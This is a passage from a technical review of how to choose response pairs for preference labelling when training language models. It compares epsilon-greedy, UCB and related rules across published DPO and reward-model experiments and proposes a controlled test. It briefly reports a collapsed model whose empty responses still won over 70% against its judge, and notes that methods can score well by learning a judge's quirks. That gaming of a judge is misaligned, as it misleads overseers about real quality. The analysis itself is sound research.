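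With DPO, the two rules designed to find large gaps gained more than two and a half times as much as random pairs, and the other three did worse than random. Melikidze and colleagues explain that double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB find good responses but then compare them with each other. Under MaxMinLCB, the preferred response scored 4.86 on average and the rejected one 4.68. The theory of cumulative regret predicts such close pairings. The researchers argue that a large gap gives a less noisy training signal than a choice between two strong answers.

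Large gaps also had a consistent advantage with DPO. On three other sets of prompts, DRTS and DeltaUCB gained between 0.088 and 0.114, compared with 0.033 to 0.052 for random pairs. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 labels from either rule gave better results than 60,000 labels from random pairs. AlpacaEval 2 contributes a large part of the average, but without it DRTS still gained 0.083 and DeltaUCB 0.067, compared with 0.036 for random pairs.

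The gains in the main table are slightly too high. In five repeat runs, DRTS averaged 0.114 and DeltaUCB 0.101 after DPO, with a standard deviation of 0.006. Both are still far above random pairs. In the same runs, their reward-model gains averaged 0.277 and 0.282, close to the 0.278 for random pairs in the main table. The repeats may not have used the settings tuned for reward models, but the advantage over random pairs is much less certain for reward models than for DPO.

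The other rules also rank differently for reward models than for DPO. InfoMax, which ties with MaxMinLCB for last place under DPO, rises to third. It beats random pairs by 0.019, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. They take the good result for random pairs as a sign that variety matters more than large gaps when training a reward model.

With IPO and SimPO, random pairs do nearly as well as pairs with large gaps. DeltaUCB's lead over random pairs shrinks to 0.003 with IPO and 0.009 with SimPO, both smaller than the variation between seeds that Melikidze and colleagues measured. DRTS keeps a lead of 0.035 with IPO, but only 0.015 with SimPO. However, random pairs needed a large dataset to do this well, while the large-gap rules reached their best results with far fewer labels. InfoMax's loss of 0.264 under IPO comes mostly from maths, where the trained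 model's score fell from 0.758 to almost zero.

### What the large-gap results depend on

DeltaUCB and DRTS use the ideas in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which found that preference training can work even when the preferred response is weak. Its success depends on how much better that response is than the rejected one. A baseline built on the same idea needs no judge because it always treats the response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as better than the one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model. With DPO, this baseline gained 0.137, more than any rule that used labels.

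This suggests that much of the DPO gain comes from the choice of responses to pair rather than from the judge's labels. If a much larger model almost always writes the better response, the label is nearly predictable without a judge. But the judge-free baseline did far worse than random pairs at training a reward model, with a gain of 0.100. It also did worse than both DRTS and random pairs under SimPO and IPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since the baseline compares the same two models every time.

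The makeup of the pool matters as well. They reran DRTS with different pools and trained by DPO:

| Models in the pool | Average gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.112 |
| 15 largest | 0.017 |
| 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 0.090 |

Most of the gain disappears when the pool comes from only the 15 largest models. DRTS can't find a large gap if every response is good. A pool generated by a single policy, as in the usual collection loop, probably has smaller gaps than a pool from 30 models, so these results may not carry over to it. The trained model also didn't generate any of the responses, so the experiment doesn't test how the choice of pairs affects a policy's later responses.

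These results also don't show how useful the UCB bonus is, because Melikidze and colleagues didn't test DeltaUCB with c = 0, which would pair the highest estimate with the lowest and so isolate the bonus's effect. The closest comparison is a baseline that used the judge's scores for all 30 responses to pair the best with the worst. It gained 0.111 with DPO, slightly less than DeltaUCB in the same table. Knowing the judge's scores exactly therefore brought no further gain, so it is doubtful that better uncertainty estimates would.

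### Ranking good responses and giving a clear signal

The two arguments concern different tasks. The calculation with 760 and 15 labels is about ranking two good responses correctly. The DPO results are about improving a model that has had no preference training, using one label per prompt. Early in training, a model may learn more from comparing good responses with bad ones, and later it may need to choose among good ones. The model used by Yang and colleagues, which benefited from small margins, had already been through a round of DPO. No experiment here switches from large gaps to close contests during training, so this explanation is untested.

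A case with a single feature shows why neither extreme is ideal. Suppose responses differ only in how detailed they are, and the learner is estimating w, the weight judges give to detail. If two responses differ by x units of detail, their rewards differ by g = wx. One label adds p(1 − p)x² to the information about w, an amount proportional to g² · p(1 − p).

| Gap g | Chance that the better response wins | g² · p(1 − p) |
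|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 |

The most informative gap is 2.4. At a gap of 0.2, the responses are so alike that the label gives little information about detail, and at a gap of 8, the label is almost certain in advance. In the calculation with rewards of 5 and 4, a close contest was best because the collector needed to rank two particular responses. A larger gap can be better when the aim is to learn a general feature of good responses.

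When reward depends on several features, two responses can be very different and still be a close contest. For example, one might give more detail and the other ask a useful clarifying question, with equal total rewards. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) derives that, for DPO, the information from a pair is p(1 − p) times the square of the difference between the two responses' gradients. Here p is the probability that the first response is preferred, and the gradients show how each response's implied reward depends on the model's parameters. The most informative pairs therefore have similar rewards but very different gradients.

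### PILAF's middle course

PILAF, the sampling method in that paper, needs neither a candidate pool nor an ensemble. For half of the pairs, both responses come from the current policy, as in passive sampling. For the other half, one response comes from an optimistic variant of the policy and the other from a pessimistic variant:

π⁺(y) ∝ π(y) · [π(y) / π_ref(y)]^β and π⁻(y) ∝ π(y) · [π(y) / π_ref(y)]^(−β).

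The optimistic variant shifts probabilities further in the direction training has moved them, and the pessimistic variant shifts them back towards the reference policy. If training has made a response 100 times as likely and β = 0.1, the optimistic variant multiplies its probability by a further 1.6 and the pessimistic variant divides it by 1.6, before rescaling. The method applies this adjustment one token at a time, so it can generate new responses directly. Generating a pair takes, on average, about 1.5 times as much computation as with passive sampling.

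The exact version of PILAF multiplies a pair's probability under passive sampling by a weight proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted chance that one response wins. A pair with a predicted gap of 2 gets 2.4 times the weight of an evenly matched pair, and a pair with a gap of 4 gets 14 times. The extra weight compensates for the lower information per label in lopsided pairs. Feng and colleagues prove that the average DPO update then points, to a first approximation, in the direction that most quickly improves the true reward minus the KL penalty.

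The PILAF experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with β = 0.1, and a reward model supplied the labels. One baseline chose the two responses out of eight with the highest and lowest implied reward, so it sought large predicted gaps without an exploration bonus. Another paired the current policy with the reference policy and used XPO's loss. The table gives the final reward minus the KL penalty, where higher is better. In "iterative" runs, the policy wrote a full set of new responses before each round of training, and in "online" runs it wrote new ones at every step.

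| How the pair was chosen | Iterative | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sampling | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Highest and lowest of eight | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| Current and reference policy | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

PILAF did best in both settings. In the iterative test, it reached the other methods' final reward about halfway through training, and Feng and colleagues estimate that this reduced labels and computation by about 40%. The same model supplied the labels and the final scores. Part of PILAF's advantage over passive sampling came from staying closer to the reference policy. In the online test, PILAF and passive sampling ended with almost the same reward, −4.88 and −4.96, but PILAF had a KL divergence of 15.4, compared with 21.5 for passive sampling.

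Choosing large predicted gaps also beat passive sampling in both settings, whereas Yang and colleagues found the opposite with a similar pool of eight responses. The differences in the PILAF test were modest, at about 0.3 each, and the two experiments used different prompts and judges. Together, they don't clearly show whether choosing large predicted gaps helps when one policy writes the whole pool.

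PILAF has no way to favour uncertain responses. Suppose the policy is the best one for the current estimates of A to D, with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities. That policy generates C 0.6% of the time, and the pessimistic variant raises this only to 0.9%. If early labels underrated C, PILAF would take almost as long as passive sampling to reveal the error.

The choice of gap is therefore separate from the choice between epsilon-greedy and UCB. A collector can keep epsilon-greedy's random pairs and change its greedy step from comparing A with B to comparing A with D. This needs no standard errors and, in the example, would raise the average estimated gap across all queries from 0.29 to 1.9 at ε = 0.1. A UCB collector can likewise widen the gap by switching to DeltaUCB, which compares C with D and so also tests the uncertain response. If Melikidze and colleagues' results carry over,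 either change could matter more for DPO than the choice between epsilon-greedy and UCB.

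## What experiments show about label savings and final quality

No published experiment appears to compare epsilon-greedy with UCB for choosing which of a language model's responses to label. Hu and colleagues tested both rules on Bradley-Terry labels, but in a simulation without language-model responses. Most experiments on language models compare random pairs with a method that uses the learner's own estimates, and that method is rarely UCB. Choosing random pairs for every query is epsilon-greedy with ε = 1, so a method that beats it might still lose to epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1.

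| How the pair was chosen | Who tested it | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Dwaracherla and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Asghari and colleagues, Oh and colleagues | Epsilon-greedy with ε = 1, or passive sampling |
| Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature | Dwaracherla and colleagues | Nearly greedy sampling (ε = 0, c = 0) |
| Most uncertain comparison | Dwaracherla and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Asghari and colleagues | A bonus with no estimated reward, so not UCB |
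| Thompson sampling | Dwaracherla and colleagues, Liu and colleagues | A random relative of UCB |
| Entropy, then largest predicted margin | Oh and colleagues | Neither rule |

Other experiments cover parts of the question. Wu and colleagues compared a bonus with no bonus in a simulation, Melikidze and colleagues compared random pairs with DeltaUCB, and Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with other losses. *CoAct* (2026), a method that combines human and AI labels, has four baselines for choosing what to label, none of which is UCB: random choice, entropy, the certainty of the predicted preference, and a mixture of the last two.

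### A direct test outside language models

*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) compared epsilon-greedy and UCB on more than 500 classification datasets. The learner saw an example, chose one of the possible classes, and found out only how good that choice was. This is an ordinary contextual bandit with numerical feedback, so the experiments used no pairs or preference labels.

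The UCB method was the optimistic version of RegCB, which *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (2018) introduced. RegCB uses every prediction function that fits the past data nearly as well as the best one. The optimistic version scores each option by the most favourable prediction from any of these functions, then chooses the option with the best score.

On each dataset, Bietti and colleagues counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant. The table shows wins minus losses for the first method named. Each range covers two ways of scoring answers, with a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or −1 and 0.

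| Comparison | 330 datasets, most settings fixed | 530 datasets, best settings for each |
|---|---|---|
| RegCB against epsilon-greedy | +68 to +120 | +84 to +125 |
| RegCB against greedy sampling | +7 to +64 | +30 to +124 |
| Greedy sampling against epsilon-greedy | +52 to +54 | +5 to +58 |

UCB beat epsilon-greedy even when each method used its best settings on every dataset. Greedy sampling also beat epsilon-greedy, and with one way of coding the losses it nearly matched RegCB. Bietti and colleagues suggest that varied examples make the greedy learner try different options without deliberate exploration. Varied prompts could have the same effect in preference collection.

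Two of the datasets resemble a candidate pool, because the learner picks one document from a short list for each search query. With up to ten documents per list, the average loss was 0.794 for RegCB (the UCB method), 0.798 for greedy sampling and 0.807 for epsilon-greedy. A learner that saw the score of every document had a loss of 0.789, about 0.005 lower than RegCB and 0.018 lower than epsilon-greedy.

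These scores favour UCB because they average the losses during learning, so every random choice counts against epsilon-greedy, as it does in cumulative regret. That penalty may not matter to a team paying annotators. If there are ten classes and the learned policy is right 80% of the time, exploring with ε = 0.1 lowers the measured accuracy to 73%, even though the learned policy is still right 80% of the time. The test doesn't show which rule would have produced the better final policy.

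Epsilon-greedy's one clear advantage was that its records gave accurate estimates of how a uniformly random policy would have performed, especially on larger datasets, while the records from greedy sampling and RegCB gave poor ones. Bietti and colleagues also tried limiting the random choices to options that could plausibly be the best, which is like leaving response D out of the random draw. This often improved on ordinary epsilon-greedy, but other methods still tended to do better.

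*Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later reported a similar comparison, in which RegCB had a net lead of 122 datasets over epsilon-greedy. But many of the datasets were easy enough for greedy sampling to do well, and about 400 had only two options, far fewer than there are when choosing a pair from sixteen responses.

### A tenfold saving with a 9-billion-parameter model

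Asghari and colleagues report the largest saving in labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on noisy Bradley-Terry labels from a reward model, which was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They used the same reward model to measure the trained model's win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

They compared four methods:

- an offline method, which collects all its labels on responses from the starting model;
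- a periodic method, which replaces the response-writing policy every 400 batches;
- an online method, which updates after every batch of 64 labels and picks a random pair from sixteen responses;
- the same online method with a different choice of pair, the one whose predicted win probability varies most across an ensemble of 100 small networks.

The last method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method with 200,000. However, this tenfold saving combines the gain from training online with the gain from choosing pairs. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates of all four methods but don't report the size of the gain over random pairs, so how much of the saving comes from selection is unclear.

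The offline and online methods differ in how many pairs they train on per label, as well as in when the labels arrive. For every labelled prompt, the offline method trains its policy on one random pair of new responses, which the reward model scores. The online methods train on the labelled pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among the sixteen responses. They then train on two more such high-low pairs from an unlabelled prompt. This makes four pairs per label, three of which have large gaps in estimated reward. Some of the label savings may therefore come from getting more training out of each label.

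The online methods also need a correction, because without one, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Policy training multiplies the change for each response by a signal, which is the response's predicted chance of winning minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to this signal prevented the collapse. If the two responses in a pair have signals of +0.2 and −0.2, a constant of 0.05 changes them to +0.25 and −0.15. The constant pushes up the probability of both responses, which may stop training from shifting probability to text that no judge has seen.

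Comparing the two online methods is a much cleaner test of selection, because they use the same loop and train the policy the same way. The version that selects pairs has a larger reward head, but a larger head didn't help the other methods.

One example suggests why selecting pairs could help. The prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, without reasons. The pair with the least variable prediction was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most variable prediction was "positive" and "Neutral." Labeling the first pair provides almost no information about what judges want. If twelve of sixteen responses said "positive" and four said "neutral", 60% of random pairs would contain the same answer twice. Epsilon-greedy would also waste labels this way if its greedy step chose the two highest-scoring responses, because these are often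 near-duplicates. Filtering out duplicates might achieve part of the gain without estimating uncertainty, but the experiment didn't test this.

The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

to the offline method and to the method that selects pairs, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted separately for each. They then extended both curves and predicted that one million labels with selection would match a billion labels offline. This stretches the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the experiment.

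The prediction is sensitive to the fitted exponents. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large with selection as without. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also has both win rates rising towards 100%, but in the group's earlier experiment, every method's win rate appeared to level off.

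### Two experiments from 2024

That earlier experiment, by Dwaracherla and colleagues, trained only a reward model and left the language model, Gemini Nano, unchanged. Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to each prompt, and one of four rules selected two of them for labelling. To test the reward model, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to a new prompt and the reward model picked the best. All differences in performance therefore came from the reward model.

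Passive sampling needed 30,000 labels to reach a level that double Thompson sampling, the best of the four, reached with about a tenth as many. Choosing the most uncertain comparison worked very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this rule keeps refining estimates of responses already known to be poor.

Boltzmann exploration was the best rule that used estimated rewards without their uncertainty, and it worked best at low temperatures, where it is close to greedy sampling. Using separate temperatures for the two responses brought no improvement. At the extreme, separate temperatures pair the highest-scoring response with a random one, as epsilon-greedy does when it replaces only one response. Of the language-model experiments here, this one comes closest to testing epsilon-greedy against a method that uses uncertainty. It suggests that good uncertainty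 estimates provide a benefit that random choice doesn't, at least for training a reward model.

One prompt shows how greedy selection can get stuck. The judge preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 labels, the reward model trained with double Thompson sampling correctly favoured that response, while the one trained with Boltzmann exploration favoured the other. The double Thompson sampling model had also been wrong at times, but its uncertainty range still included the right answer, so it kept exploring. This is only one prompt, and the difference in quality was small.

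Liu and colleagues also updated the language model, training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, with a reward model as judge. Their method, SEA (sample-efficient alignment), keeps an ensemble of reward models and picks responses by Thompson sampling. It needed a half to a fifth as many labels as passive online training and did better at all three sizes.

SEA also trains the policy on labels that its own ensemble generates, so its lead doesn't come only from how it chooses pairs. In a test on the smallest model, with the same ensemble and policy training but no generated labels, Thompson sampling still did better than passive sampling when the ensemble picked the best of several responses at test time. Adding the generated labels improved the result further. Another version copied the 2024 approach of Dwaracherla and colleagues, which keeps the language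 model fixed. It stopped improving once the reward model had settled, because the responses never got better.

The same study tested whether the best rule depends on who reads the responses. One version used Thompson sampling to choose both responses. Another used it for the first response, then chose the opponent that made the comparison most uncertain. A third chose the pair whose comparison was most uncertain. Thompson sampling for both gave the best responses during collection but the worst trained model. Choosing the most uncertain pair gave the worst responses during collection. Using Thompson sampling for only the first response gave the best trained model.

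Dwaracherla and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with double Thompson sampling eventually beating pure uncertainty sampling. The difference in training could explain this. Liu and colleagues point out that choosing both responses by Thompson sampling tends to pair two good ones, which gives the policy only small updates. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained no policy on their pairs, so this disadvantage didn't affect their results.

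### Random pairs against entropy and margin

The clearest negative result is from Oh and colleagues, who found no consistent gain from active selection. They tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using online DPO. Their active method, called active preference learning (APL), has two steps:

1. Keep the prompts for which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that their average probability is low.
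2. Among those prompts, label the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward.

The baseline was to label random pairs under the same label budget. Each model was trained with three random seeds. The metrics were the win rate against the starting model, judged by a reward model or a GPT-5 model, and the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

On the harmlessness task, APL and random pairs each had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations of model and judge. On general instructions, random pairs had the higher rate in six of nine combinations. Six of these 21 combinations used a GPT-5 model as judge, and random pairs did better in all six. With the full GPT-5 model as judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its starting point in 54.7% of comparisons after training on random pairs and in 49.0% after APL, which is no improvement.

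APL's main benefit was fewer collapses. On harmlessness with the Beaver reward model as judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points of benchmark accuracy after training on random pairs, and gained 0.1 with APL. With DeBERTa, a weaker judge, the model lost 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 with APL. The losses varied greatly between seeds, which suggests that only some runs collapsed.

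The protection didn't hold in every test. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the DeBERTa judge lost 9.4 points with APL and gained 1.1 with random pairs. With the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods. Random pairs led to an average loss of more than 9 points in six of the 21 tests, and APL did in three. Each test used only three seeds, so a single bad run can produce an average loss this large.

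A win rate can be very misleading, as one of the collapses shows. The average length of sixteen sampled responses from Gemma-2B fell from 206 characters at the start to 4 after 300 steps. After 500 steps every sampled response was empty, yet the judge still gave the model a win rate above 70%.

APL also took about 20 times as long per cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model, at 181 seconds on a GPU compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. The extra time is hard to justify when a model supplies the labels, but it matters less when people do. Even if each of the 625 training steps needed a full cycle, APL would add about 30 GPU-hours per run, which probably costs far less than several thousand human judgements.

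These results are evidence against APL but not against UCB, because UCB's standard error shrinks as the collector gathers labels, while the entropy APL uses can stay high however many labels there are. For example, a request to name any animal has high entropy even if judges like every answer equally. Oh and colleagues note that they tested only one active method, and that models with 70 billion parameters or more might behave differently.

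### Why the results differ

The choice of selection rule explains part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues also tested a form of APL, which saved many labels with the 1-billion-parameter model but performed almost the same as passive sampling at 6.9 billion. Their own method still beat passive sampling at the larger size in the same experiment, so the weak results for APL are consistent with the gains from Thompson sampling. The same method name can also refer to different rules. *CoAct* describes a rule that picks the least certain preferences and attributes it to the same earlier work, while Oh and colleagues pick the largest margins.

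Another explanation, from Oh and colleagues, is that modern models already write such good and varied responses that random pairs are informative enough. This can't be the full explanation, because the 9-billion-parameter model that gained from selection in the Google DeepMind experiment was larger than any of theirs.

How training uses a label may matter more. With a separate reward model, a label on an uncertain pair improves its scoring of many other responses, and the policy can then train on pairs that nobody labelled. With DPO, the labelled pair is the training example. If its two responses are nearly the same, the policy learns little from it, even if the label would have been useful to a reward model. The results of Melikidze and colleagues fit this explanation, since choosing the most uncertain pair worked better than choosing pairs at random for reward models but worse for DPO.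 The successful experiment by Asghari and colleagues used a separate reward model, while Oh and colleagues used DPO.

A larger candidate pool also tends to contain better responses for a selection rule to choose from. If response quality follows a normal distribution, the best of two responses is on average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of sixteen 1.8 and the best of 100 2.5. The two experiments from Google DeepMind used pools of sixteen and 100. Oh and colleagues define their margin rule for two responses per prompt, so it chooses between prompts more than between responses.

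Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of methods. When Liu and colleagues replaced their reward model with GPT-4o-mini, APL learned quickly at first but then fell behind passive sampling, while XPO, which had fallen short of passive sampling with the original judge, did better than it. Unlike the reward model, GPT-4o-mini did not always give the same answer to the same pair. SEA did best with both judges. In most of these experiments the same judge also supplied the final win rate, so a method could score well by learning the judge's quirks faster. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving is open to this objection.

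The studies also report success in different units, and a large saving in labels can correspond to a modest gain in quality. Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons, and the share it loses shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in labels. A method that matches this model with a tenth of the labels would then raise the win rate to only 76% if it used the original number of labels. A better reward model may not produce a better language model either. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which develops a way to choose labels for training a reward model, leaves open how the reward model's performance affects the final language model.

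### An experiment that would isolate ε and c

A decisive test would vary only ε and c. Every version would use the same starting model, prompts, pool size, policy training, label budget and ensemble of reward models. Greedy sampling and epsilon-greedy would use the ensemble's average score and ignore the spread. If they used a single reward model instead, UCB might win only because an ensemble predicts rewards more accurately.

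The selection rule could be a single procedure with two settings, which picks a random pair with probability ε and otherwise the two responses with the highest totals of average score and bonus. Five versions would answer most of the question:

| Version | ε | c |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sampling | 1 | not used |
| Greedy sampling | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy | tuned | 0 |
| UCB | 0 | tuned |
| Both | small | tuned |

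Each rule should get the same number of tuning runs, on prompts that the final test doesn't use. The results should also include runs at half and double the tuned values, to show how much a poor setting worsens performance.

The comparison also needs a control for the amount of exploration. Suppose UCB, at its tuned c, picks a different pair from greedy sampling in 20% of queries. An extra run of epsilon-greedy with ε of about 0.2 would depart from the greedy choice about as often, but at random. If UCB still did better, its advantage would come from which pairs it explores.

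The experiment could start with a fixed policy that writes sixteen responses to each of 20,000 prompts. The judge would score all 320,000 responses. The researchers would draw and store one label for each possible pair, so that two rules choosing the same pair would get the same label. They could then test many values of ε and c on these labels. A second stage would run the full loop, with the policy updated after each batch. This stage is necessary because a rule can also affect which responses the policy writes later.

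The researchers would measure the quality of the responses shown to the judge and of the final model at several label budgets, such as 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000. For the final model, they would train a fresh copy of the starting model on each set of labels and evaluate it with a different judge. They should also check benchmark accuracy and response length, to catch collapses like Gemma-2B's. Because large gaps may work better for DPO, they would repeat the main comparison in two other ways, first by pairing the response that has the highest total with the lowest-scoring response, and then by training the policy through a separate reward model.

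Three seeds per version would be too few. In the tests by Oh and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2.7 points of win rate. With a standard deviation of 2 points, an experiment needs about 16 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 63 runs per version. Testing five versions with 16 runs each would take 80 runs, so the full loop would probably have to use a small model.

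The researchers could test the mechanism directly by giving the reward model a few hundred false labels against one good kind of response, such as those that ask a clarifying question, and then counting how many correct labels each rule needs to fix the error. UCB should fix it sooner if the standard error for those responses is still large. In a second test, the researchers would shrink that standard error, which should make UCB sample the responses too rarely but leave epsilon-greedy unaffected. Combining UCB with a small ε would show whether the added random exploration is enough to prevent this, and how many extra labels it requires when the standard errors are accurate.
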